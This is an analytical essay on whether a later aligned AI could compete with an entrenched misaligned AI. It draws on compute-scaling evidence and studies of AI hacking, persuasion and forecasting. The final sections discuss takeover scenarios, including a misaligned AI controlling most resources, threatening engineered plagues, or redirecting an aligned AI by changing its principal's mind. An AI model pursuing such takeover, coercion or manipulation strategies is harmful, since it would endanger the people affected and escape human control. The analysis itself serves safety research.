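AlphaZero sees the whole board and knows the rules exactly, so it can generate as many accurate practice games as its compute allows. No side in a real conflict has such a simulator for its rival, for the economy or for most of physics. More compute can still help when the data come from the real world. Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in the US weather service's computing power was associated with a drop of about a third of a degree Fahrenheit in the error of its three-day temperature forecasts. But forecasters also gained satellites and other sensors over the same decades,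 and the fit doesn't separate their effect from that of computing power.

Even in poker, both players know the odds of every hidden card. The solved version is also small compared with any real conflict, yet solving it took about 900 years of processor time.

Another difference is that players take turns, which probably makes games understate the value of compute. A chess engine that thinks a thousand times faster than its opponent still gets only one move for each of the opponent's moves. In a real conflict, a faster system could act many times before a slower one responded. It could also use what it won to obtain more compute, whereas each side's compute stays the same throughout these experiments.

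Because the rules of these games are fixed, the experiments also apply only to contests between sides at the technology ceiling, and they cover a small range of compute. Jones's largest training runs used about 10^17 FLOP, and going from random to perfect play on his largest board takes roughly four orders of magnitude more compute. An entrenched system using all the Sun's light could have a lead of about nine orders of magnitude over a rival limited to the light that reaches Earth.

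Research on open-ended tasks comes a little closer to real work. Liu and colleagues tested four AI agents built on language models, including Claude Code and Codex, on fourteen problems in programming and machine learning that have no known best answer. Each agent could read and write up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the researchers rated its best answer so far at each point. At small budgets, several agents gained more than 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in tokens. At the largest budgets, all four gained less than 400 on the pooled results, so several fresh attempts would have worked better than continuing with one. In programming contests that lasted for days, the best human contestants kept improving faster than the agents and overtook them.

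In Liu and colleagues' setting, a tenfold increase in compute adds at least 400 points, because anyone can use the extra compute to make more attempts and keep the best. This requires a reliable score for each attempt and the chance to try again. Neither side in a war would have both, so a lead in compute could matter less in war than on a programming benchmark, at least for decisions that can't be rehearsed.

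## Measured scaling of language models

Language models are far more general than programs that only play Hex, and developers have trained them with vastly more compute. If an intelligence ceiling were close, their performance might already be levelling off as compute grows. Some measures of performance are levelling off, but mostly because those measures have a maximum.

### Why a floor on prediction error is not a ceiling on ability

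In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss falls as a power law when compute, data or model size grows. Later that year Tom Henighan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, found the same pattern in models of images, video and mathematics, and found that each curve has a floor, a level that the loss approaches but doesn't go below. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling law, in which the floor for text is 1.7 nats per token. The floor exists because some text, such as the name a novelist gives the next character, can't be fully predicted with any amount of compute.

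The Chinchilla formula implies that today's large models are already close to the floor on loss. It predicts a loss of about 1.84 for a model trained on 10^25 FLOP and about 1.77 for one trained on a hundred times as much. Someone who measured ability by loss would conclude that the extra compute had barely improved the model.

Loss is an average over every token, and the tokens that test ability are rare. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the crucial step in an argument. If a better model gives the right token a probability of 90% instead of 10%, it gets that step right nine times as often, but its average loss falls by only about 0.0002 nats.

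Predicting text can also take more skill than writing it. A document might give a 600-digit number followed by its two prime factors. The writer only had to multiply two primes, which is easy. To predict the factors, a model has to factor the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. To reach the floor on documents like this, a model would have to be much better at mathematics than the people who wrote them.

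Developers also train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards results such as a correct answer or a working program. The floor on error in predicting human text doesn't limit how well a model can do on these tasks.

### A score with no maximum

Epoch AI tries to measure general ability with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems). Epoch infers how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that took several of them, and performance on harder benchmarks is stronger evidence of general ability. Like an Elo rating, the index has no maximum. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

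Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a similar index for mathematics, built on this formula:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The success rate on each question levels off near 100%, but the ability score can keep rising as long as someone can write harder questions.

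Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem in written steps before they answer. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by 6 points a year.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Another estimate starts from the world's total AI computing capacity, which was doubling every 7 months in January 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, or growing about 3.3 times a year. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms multiply this by a further 3 to 6 times a year, so effective compute grows by about 10 to 20 times a year. Each tenfold increase in effective compute has therefore come with roughly 11 to 14 more points on the index.

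The score rises logarithmically with compute, by the same amount each time compute is multiplied by ten. If the pattern held, a thousandfold lead in effective compute would mean a gap of 32 to 42 points. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, is 32 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 43 ahead of Claude 2, which came out in July 2023. A thousandfold lead would thus equal two or three years of recent progress, however much both sides grew.

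The lead looks different when measured by task length. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. Epoch AI found that the logarithm of the time horizon has risen roughly in a straight line over time. Task length has therefore grown roughly as a power of effective compute, so a fixed compute ratio gives a widening gap in task length, as it did for the longest plan in the example of rare errors.

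Epoch fits its lines to release dates, so they link the index to compute only indirectly. Anything else that grew exponentially over the same years, such as research spending, would fit equally well. The number of index points gained per tenfold increase in compute also isn't fixed. Genewein and colleagues describe growth in compute as fairly steady over the past decade, yet the index began to rise faster. Reasoning models, heavier use of reinforcement learning and more inference compute coincided in late 2024. But in an earlier analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, some months before the first reasoning model, so the cause isn't settled.

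The speed-up may also be limited to certain kinds of tasks. Three of the four measures in Epoch AI's April 2026 report improved two to three times as fast once reasoning models arrived. Those three draw mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is therefore easy to apply. On the fourth, WeirdML, models have five attempts to write working code without outside tools, and scores improved no faster than before. Epoch suggests that developers hadn't trained for such conditions, though it had only about a year of earlier scores for comparison.

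Epoch tested eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, and none of them approaches a maximum. The test could therefore have detected a slowdown as a bend in a line, but it could not estimate the height of a ceiling.

### Why every single benchmark levels off

A score on one benchmark can't exceed 100%, and Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. FrontierMath's Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, saturated faster. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% early in 2026, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 88%. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% for the company's newest model. The models had nearly run out of problems in that set, but they hadn't reached the limit of mathematical ability.

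Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted curves of this kind to about 7,000 models and six benchmarks. They estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of training compute. The curve they chose is

score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + β log₁₀ C)))

where C is the compute for the first stage of training, y₀ is the lowest score, L is how far the score can rise above it, and y₀ + L can't exceed 100%.

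| Benchmark | What it tests | Estimated top score at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% |
| BBH | Assorted hard reasoning problems | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many academic subjects | 56.3% |
| MATH level 5 | The hardest competition mathematics in the set | 53.9% |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% |

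These curves can't be evidence of an intelligence ceiling, because their formula makes them level off. The more flexible curve that Zhang and colleagues also tried levels off by design too. Their results do show that compute can predict top scores. On four of the six benchmarks, a curve fitted to older models also described newer ones well, so the top score for a given amount of compute stayed about the same.

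Mathematics was the main exception. Among models with 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, the estimated top score on MATH level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. The early score was therefore far below the limit for models of that size. On MMLU-Pro, the estimate for models of that size rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage.

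Better methods seem to have let small models catch up on reasoning much more than on stored knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, likewise finds that accuracy on its knowledge test rises strongly with size among models with public weights. A latecomer with little compute might therefore reason nearly as well as its rival but store fewer facts. It could partly compensate by looking facts up, which takes time but doesn't require a larger model.

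The benchmarks also overlap a good deal. Zhang and colleagues reduced the six scores to a few factors. Three of these accounted for about 95% of the variation, and only the first rose clearly with compute. This supports Epoch's decision to summarise general ability in one number, but it provides little evidence about abilities the benchmarks don't cover, such as outwitting an opponent.

### What longer thinking buys

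All these figures relate performance to training or to total effective compute. A side can also spend compute on letting a trained model think for longer. Toby Ord found in 2025 that the returns to this diminished sharply when measured by METR's time horizon.

A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, shows a similar pattern on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines scores from tests of knowledge work, coding, science and other subjects. Artificial Analysis ran the model at five levels of effort, and it scored 43, 52, 55, 55 and 57, from lowest effort to highest. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, each task cost $1.42 and took 3.6 minutes at the lowest level, compared with $6.24 and 22.2 minutes at the highest. The highest level cost 4.4 times as much as the lowest and scored 14 points higher, with 9 of those points coming from the first increase in effort.

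The flattening may occur because extra thinking helps less and less, or because the model already answers every test question it can and the rest are too hard at any practical length of thought. The chess network described earlier also gained less from each tenfold increase in search, but it was still improving at 100,000 searches a move.

A larger model also costs much more for a modest gain. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, in *The Decoder*, reports that running the whole Intelligence Index cost $9,940 with Claude Fable 5 and $4,970 with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 5.7% higher. Because these prices include profit, they are a poor guide to the compute each model used. On a test of professional work rated in Elo points, Fable 5 led by 42, which by the Elo formula means winning about 56% of comparisons. On Epoch AI's index, the two models are about 5 points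 apart, or four months of progress at the recent rate.

Small gains of this kind would favour the latecomer if the contest consisted of fixed tasks. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year, so a task costing $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. They make an exception for conflicts such as cyber-defence, where cheaper AI gives both attackers and defenders a reason to use more of it, and only the most capable models may be good enough.

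### An estimate in IQ points

A forum estimate from 2026 converts increases in effective compute into IQ points. On a typical IQ test question, the chance of a correct answer rises along an S-shaped curve, going from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. AI benchmarks show similar curves when plotted against the logarithm of effective compute, and most go from 10% to 90% over roughly a tenfold increase. Matching the widths of the two curves makes a tenfold increase in effective compute worth about 50 IQ points, with a plausible range of 25 to 100.

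On this estimate, a limit on available compute also limits intelligence. According to the forum argument, IQ 3000 may be physically impossible for any mind in the solar system. The table compares that claim with Forethought's estimate that effective compute can grow by at most about 32 more orders of magnitude, even with all the Sun's output.

| IQ points per tenfold compute | Lead from a thousandfold compute ratio | Orders of magnitude from IQ 100 to IQ 3000 |
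|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 points | 116 |
| 50 | 150 points | 58 |
| 100 | 300 points | 29 |

The conclusion holds at 25 and 50 IQ points per tenfold increase in effective compute. It fails at 100, the top of the estimate's range, where IQ 3000 needs slightly less compute than Forethought thinks could exist. The figure of 50 is a guess. An online project that tests models on IQ questions kept off the internet has measured gains of only 15 to 20 points a year, which is below the bottom of the range if effective compute grows tenfold a year. In the forum argument, this rate is a lower bound, because a model with very uneven skills raises its score more slowly on a whole test than on any one question.

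Commenters objected that benchmarks have this shape by design, since nobody publishes a test that models already pass, and designers adjust the difficulty so that scores don't reach the top too quickly. Scores would then follow a similar curve whether AI was improving quickly or slowly. The reply was that the curves are simple and symmetrical only on a logarithmic scale of compute, which makes that scale the natural one. This supports using a logarithm, but not the estimated number of IQ points per tenfold increase in compute. A benchmark mixes questions of many difficulties, so its curve is wider than the curve for any one question, and comparing it with single IQ questions would make that estimate too low.

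At the middle rate, a hundredfold lead in compute gives a lead of 100 IQ points. Even if this estimate is only roughly right, a system that far ahead could find tasks that it does reliably and its opponent reliably fails, and steer the conflict towards them. Choosing a larger board in Hex has the same effect. These gains also require more and better data. Training on ten times the compute takes about three times as much data, and people of ordinary intelligence may not be able to write data of the quality needed.

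### Have followers caught up?

If shared methods were enough to close a compute gap, the developers of open-weight models should be catching up with their better-funded rivals. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while a closed model is available only as a service. The table below uses index scores from Epoch AI to compare five leading open-weight models, each with the best closed model of its time. The lag is the time since a closed model first reached the same score.

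| Open-weight model | Released | Score | Best closed score then | Gap in points | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | 130.0 | 1.0 | 1 month |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.7 | 3.0 | 1 month |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 150.3 | 4.2 | 7 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 158.6 | 7.6 | 5 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 162.5 | 5.2 | 4 months |

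The followers have neither caught up nor fallen steadily further behind. The lags are imprecise. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3 is 154.7 to 159.7, which would put its lag at about 3 to 7 months. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight developers may tune their models more aggressively for benchmarks, in which case the real gap is larger. It gives a similar figure for Chinese models, which include most of the leading open-weight ones. They have lagged the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023.

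Under the logarithmic pattern, a steady compute ratio between leaders and followers produces a steady lag. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a lag of 4 to 7 months corresponds to a ratio of about 2 to 4. The developers don't publish enough about their hardware to check this. If the leaders' training runs actually use ten times as much compute, followers with equal methods would be about a year behind. A shorter lag would then mean that the followers gain something by imitating the leaders, for instance by training on the outputs of closed models.

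A latecomer could imitate an entrenched system only if it had access to that system's outputs or methods, and it would have nothing left to imitate once it reached the technology ceiling. A lag measured in months makes sense only while the leader is still improving.

### How far the measurements reach

Epoch's trend for reasoning models rests on 21 months of releases, from September 2024 to June 2026. Effective compute grew by about 2 orders of magnitude in that time, or 3 to 4 counting from GPT-4 in March 2023. Forethought estimates that better software and chips alone could add about 18 more orders of magnitude. If the index kept gaining 11 to 14 points for each one, the best score would rise by another 200 to 250 points. Only 36 points separate GPT-4 from Claude Fable 5, and nobody knows what a score at least 200 points higher would mean.

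Epoch AI extends its own line only to January 2027, about seven months past the last model in the fit. It projects a score of 170, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176.

Language models have so far shown no sign of an intelligence ceiling, but a ceiling even a few orders of magnitude away might not show up in these data. Jones's Hex ratings, for example, rose at a steady rate until they leveled off at perfect play.

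## AI systems in hacking, persuasion and forecasting

An AI could keep getting smarter without getting much better at the activities that decide a conflict. Two pairs of computer scientists have argued that some of these activities have low task ceilings and that skilled people already perform close to them. If they are right, an entrenched system's extra compute would help it less in a conflict than its lead on general tests suggests.

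### Two arguments for low ceilings

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple software tools, at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. In an interview with the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, Narayanan gave two reasons why AI would not far surpass professionals at most tasks. First, people are sometimes limited by missing knowledge. Doctors would do better if medical research had discovered more, but thinking faster wouldn't help them much. Second, people sometimes already perform as well as the task allows. For example, he doubts that any text could persuade readers of something they never wanted to believe.

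Research can fill gaps in medical knowledge, so those gaps would no longer be a limit at the technology ceiling. A limit on how persuasive a text can be would remain, and it would hold back the entrenched system as much as the latecomer.

A 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, *ai is not normal technology*, objects that people may be near the limit of human ability at a task without being near the limit of what is possible. Human accuracy at predicting protein shapes stalled at about 40%, and then the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. This is a good reason to distrust any ceiling inferred from human performance alone. But a protein's shape follows from fixed physical laws, while an election result depends on millions of people who react to one another, so forecasting could still have a low ceiling.

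Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that in long-term strategy, even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb beyond some horizon, because small uncertainties grow with time and large numbers of people are hard to predict. Complex weather models, for example, beat simple ones by a wide margin over a few days and by less and less after that. Barak and Edelman conclude that AI will have its greatest advantage in work that someone can check soon after it is done, such as engineering, and a much smaller one in running a company or a country.

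They also cite test scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and future doctors about 1.2. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about 3 standard deviations above average. This is weak evidence about superintelligence because it compares people within a narrow range of ability, and companies may choose leaders for their contacts or ambition.

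The argument about chaos is stronger, but chaos limits a forecasting lead without removing it. Suppose that errors in a forecast double every five days. A side whose measurements and calculations are a thousand times as precise as its rival's can forecast about 50 days further ahead with the same accuracy, because its errors take about ten more doublings to reach the same size. If both sides then become a thousand times more precise, the lead is still 50 days. That could decide a campaign lasting a few weeks but would hardly matter to a plan lasting a century.

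### Hacking: do the flaws run out?

Barak and Edelman exempt hacking from their argument and expect AI to surpass people at it. Hacking is a short-horizon task because an attacker can tell quickly whether an attempt has worked. Measurements of language models support this expectation, since recent progress has been fastest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. But surpassing human hackers would not show that a side with more compute keeps its advantage over another AI.

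That depends largely on whether flaws in software run out. A program that nobody changes has a finite number of flaws. A defender who found and fixed all of them would be at the task ceiling, and no attacker, however intelligent, could break in through that program.

Barak and Edelman suggest that people with AI tools might greatly expand the use of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. They add that checking a proof is generally easier than finding it. A latecomer could therefore use a lot of compute once to prove its software secure, and nothing its rival computed later would make the proof false. But the proof would cover only what the specification stated, so an attacker could still look for a mistake in the specification, a fault in the hardware, or a person with access who could be persuaded to help.

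The contrary view is that security is a spending contest, in which the side that searches hardest finds flaws the other has missed. A simple model, which is an illustration and not a measurement, shows what separates the two views. Suppose a defender repairs every flaw that costs less than its budget to find. An attacker with r times that budget can then find only the flaws whose cost lies between the two budgets. If there are on average k flaws in each tenfold range of cost, scattered at random, the chance that the attacker finds at least one is

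P = 1 − e^(−k × log₁₀ r)

| Flaws per tenfold range of cost (k) | Attacker has 10 times the budget | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 26% | 45% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

If k stays the same however hard the flaws become to find, multiplying both sides' budgets by a million wouldn't change the attacker's chances, and either side could always gain by outspending the other. If k falls towards zero, the program approaches its ceiling, and even a millionfold lead is worth little. To find out which is true of a given program, researchers would have to search it repeatedly with larger budgets, repairing every flaw before the next search.

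New code brings new flaws, so a defender is safest running little software and rarely changing it. This could favour a latecomer AI with one small, isolated system over an entrenched AI that runs factories, power grids and communications worldwide. The latecomer would still have trouble exploiting this advantage, because in the model an attacker with a smaller budget than the defender's finds no flaws. Real searches are less orderly, and the Go experiments showed that an attacker with far less training compute than its target can find a weakness the target's own training missed. Trained neural networks like those Go programs would probably be much harder to prove secure than ordinary code.

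### Persuasion: better than experts, but weakly tied to scale

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, led three studies on how AI's persuasiveness changes with model size and how it compares with people's.

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked 25,982 American adults for their views on a policy. Some first read one short message from a human writer or from one of 24 language models, and others read nothing. Messages from a model of average size moved opinion by about 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. The most advanced models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers. The best-fitting curve implies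 that a model with 100 times as many parameters as the largest tested would move opinion only about 1.25 points more.

Larger models seemed to be more persuasive mainly because their messages were more often coherent, on topic and on the assigned side of the argument. The most advanced models already got the highest possible score on these measures. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that the persuasiveness of single messages may soon reach an effective ceiling.

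Conversation leaves more room for skill than a single message does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a single message from the same model. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect, or 1.8 among models that the researchers had tuned in the same way.

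The researchers found no reliable link between compute and persuasion among models that developers had tuned. The estimated gain was 0.3 points per tenfold increase in compute, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points in persuasion, more than the researchers expected from a hundredfold increase in compute. They also trained a separate model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies. Choosing replies this way raised a small 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o.

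For now, a latecomer could make up for a large compute disadvantage with better training methods. At the technology ceiling, both sides would have the best methods, leaving only the effect of scale. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase in compute, a thousandfold lead would add about 5 points per conversation if the trend continued. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that there may be hard psychological limits to how far anyone can be persuaded.

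The third study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports four experiments in which 6,923 people each talked by text with an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had paid time to prepare, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
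|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top laypeople from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. When they compared each group with the AI's results from the same experiment, the gap narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1. No individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI. In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to a charity, and the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

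The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12, and this number closely predicted persuasion across all the groups.

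The human experts were therefore not at the ceiling for a live text conversation, though they may be close to it for short, slow messages. The unrestricted AI may also be close to the ceiling for live conversation. Over six or seven exchanges it wrote about 1,900 words, which take roughly eight minutes to read, and the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A system with a thousand times the compute could write far more, but people couldn't read it all in that time. It would have to find better arguments, and the best available measure of how much that helps is the slope of 1.6 points per tenfold increase in compute.

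These results don't quite test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because the participants changed their minds about public policy or gave away some pence, which is far from acting against their own interests. The AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

Because the effect of a single conversation fades, persuading people may depend more on reaching them often than on arguing slightly better. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness across digital content, and that whoever controls an AI system can decide which positions it will argue for. An entrenched system that ran most communications could keep a latecomer from being heard at all, even if the latecomer were more persuasive.

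Refusing to lie may not put an aligned latecomer at much of a further disadvantage. In the 2025 conversations, telling a model to make up information didn't make it significantly more persuasive, and in the 2026 experiments accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. But participants were poor at noticing false claims, so an honest side couldn't count on people catching its rival's lies.

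### Forecasting: not yet better than the best people

In mid-2026, AI was still behind the best human forecasters but improving quickly. According to *ai is not normal technology*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, found that language models had passed the median member of the public but were about 20% behind superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. The institute projected that the models would catch up with superforecasters by mid-2027.

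The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts forecasters on a common scale based on results from the forecasting site Metaculus. The blogger describes all the figures as approximate and some as guesses.

| Forecaster | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Answering 50% to every question | −20 |
| Average person | 0 |
| Best AI model without extra tools | 20 |
| Average of a crowd's forecasts | 25 |
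| Best AI system built for forecasting | 30 |
| Professional human forecasters | 35 |
| Best human team, in good conditions | 40–50 |
| Perfect foresight | 100 |

Better tools and instructions add about 10 points to an AI's score on this scale, twice the remaining gap between the best AI system and the professionals. The scores don't show how much extra compute adds, because the systems differ in many ways at once and progress over time reflects better methods as well as more hardware.

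Nobody expects a score of 100, because some events are unpredictable for any mind. People disagree about how low the ceiling is. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, suspects people are already near it. The markets in that study beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on films' box-office takings. Astral Codex Ten replies that sports are a poor guide, since leagues use salary caps and draft systems to keep teams evenly matched. In one test of this, skilled forecasters improved on the baseline Brier score (the squared gap between a forecast probability and what happened) by 0.04 in sports and by 0.13 on Metaculus, whose questions are mostly about geopolitics.

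The blogger then makes three guesses at where AI might stop improving. The lowest, 56, assumes that AI will beat people by as much as prediction markets beat simple models. The middle guess, 65, assumes another gain as large as the one the best human team made over ordinary superforecasters. The highest, 85, is based on chess, where the best programs can now give top players a handicap worth 2.4 pawns and still win. This guess assumes that the best human forecasters are as far from perfect as the best human chess players were.

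For events that a prediction market rates at 50% and that do happen, the three systems would on average give probabilities of 54%, 56% and 62%. These averages understate how often each system would be right. If a forecaster's probabilities are accurate and always equally far from 50%, an average of 54% means that it answers about 64% or 36% to each question, and an average of 62% means about 75% or 25%. If each side acted on whichever outcome it thought likelier, the weaker forecaster would be right about 64 times in 100 and the stronger one about 75 times. The side with the better forecasts could still lose any single decision, but its advantage would add up over hundreds of them.

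How much skill can improve a forecast also depends on the question. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) describes exercises that asked experts for forecasts 10, 25, 50 and 100 years ahead. It calls the idea of naming the president of the United States 25 years in advance far-fetched. Things that change slowly, such as national borders or countries' rankings by wealth, are more predictable, and some are too easy to predict to show any skill. Extra intelligence would help most with questions between these extremes. A latecomer could probably foresee the slow growth of its rival's energy supply about as well as the rival could, and neither could foresee every accident.

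### When the opponent is another AI

Nearly all of this evidence compares AI with people, or tests it on questions and programs that don't adapt to it. Beating human experts shows that they were below the ceiling, but not how far apart two AI systems would be if both had surpassed people. Two systems that both beat every human debater could differ by only a few points in persuasion, even if one had a thousand times as much compute.

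*Two AI Metrics Diverged* gives persuasiveness as an example of a capability in which a compute lead lasts only if the measure that matters has no maximum. Opinion measured on a 100-point scale has a maximum, but control of a government may go to whichever side is slightly more persuasive. Two AI systems arguing opposite sides to the same people would also answer each other's points, which none of Hackenburg's experiments tested.

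Different things set the ceiling in hacking, persuasion and forecasting. In persuasion, the human audience sets it, because people's reading speed and patience don't grow with the rivals' intelligence. In a contest over human opinion, a latecomer might therefore reach the ceiling with far less compute than its rival, though this wouldn't help if people no longer held any power that the rivals need. In hacking, the defender's own work can lower the attacker's chances, perhaps to zero, so a latecomer might hold out against a more intelligent attacker without matching its intelligence.

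Unlike an election, a rival can deliberately make itself hard to forecast, by randomising its moves or feigning an intention. A more able system might see through a feint, but it could not predict a random choice. An entrenched system could also make the world easier to predict by controlling more of it. Barak and Edelman's forecasting horizon would then be further away for that system than for a newcomer, even if both could reason equally well.

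Barak and Edelman imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a firm run entirely by AI, and expect the all-AI firm to have little advantage. If this carries over to two AI systems, a latecomer that planned less well than its entrenched rival wouldn't lose much as a result, as long as its engineering was as good. At the technology ceiling the latecomer's designs would be as good as its rival's, but it would have less compute to adapt them and respond to attacks. That work is short-range and checkable, and Barak and Edelman's argument doesn't reduce the rival's advantage in it.

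## Arguments and scenarios about a later aligned AI facing an entrenched one

Barak and Edelman's two firms start out equal, but a later aligned AI would face a rival that already runs the world. A small body of writing addresses this contest directly through arguments and invented scenarios, and much of it starts from Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption.

### From a share of resources to a share of the future

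Christiano explained the strategy-stealing assumption in 2019 with an example in which unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans, helped by aligned AI, control the other 99%. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor had argued that the humans could then expect 99% of the influence over the long-run future. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI and each as good at gaining influence, the 100 players differ only in their goals. Each can therefore expect 1% of the influence, and the human groups together can expect 99%.

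The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use, a group of humans with similar resources has one that gains about as much flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later. Christiano finds this most plausible for gathering resources. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and an AI that serves people can both earn money, build factories and settle other planets. Their strategies need to differ only when they use what they have gathered. Neither has to spy on the other, as long as both can search for plans equally well.

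Taylor proved her result only under narrow conditions. One theorem covers a very specific type of game, and another requires the larger group to know the other players' strategies in advance. Christiano therefore treats the assumption as a plausible default.

The argument also favours the larger side. Suppose the misaligned system holds 99% and the latecomer 1%. Where Taylor's argument applies, the latecomer can expect at most 1% of the future, because its rival can act like 99 players of the latecomer's size when that works best and concentrate its forces when it doesn't. The latecomer is too small to copy a concentrated strategy. The name "strategy-stealing" comes from an argument that the first player in Hex must have a winning strategy, whereas a latecomer moves second.

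The game experiments show how strong the assumption is. Suppose a side's strength grows as its compute to the power β, and R is its rival's compute divided by its own. Its chance of winning is then

1 / (1 + R^β)

If β is 1, as in the random-number game, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the compute, as Christiano's assumption implies. Hex, at 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, has a β of 1.25, so the larger side wins more than its share. Connect Four and Pentago have a β of 0.55, so the larger side wins less than its share. But in those games each side makes one move at a time, however many chips it owns. In a conflict where numbers matter, the larger side can always act as many small players instead, and any advantage from its greater intelligence would add to a proportional share.

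At the technology ceiling, neither side has secret inventions, which removes one way for the assumption to fail. But if ability keeps rising with compute, the larger side can search more of the ways to combine known technologies and find plans that the smaller side misses. If ability is capped, the two sides plan equally well and differ only in quantity. A latecomer that can run 10,000 copies of the best possible mind would then face an entrenched AI running 990,000 equally able copies.

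### Strategies that only one side can use

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, several of which bear on a destructive conflict. An aligned AI has to keep people alive, partly because it needs them to work out what they want. A paperclip maximiser can threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems people depend on, while the aligned AI has no equivalent threat. Christiano notes that machines may be fragile too, because they depend on complicated infrastructure. An opponent can also redirect an AI whose goal is to do whatever a certain person wants by changing that person's mind.

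Threats can also win a group more than its resources would otherwise get it. A group with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, and those with the other 99% can't copy that threat. An aligned latecomer would be in the small group's position, but it could hardly make such a threat, because carrying it out would also kill the people it protects. Its rival would know this and could ignore the threat.

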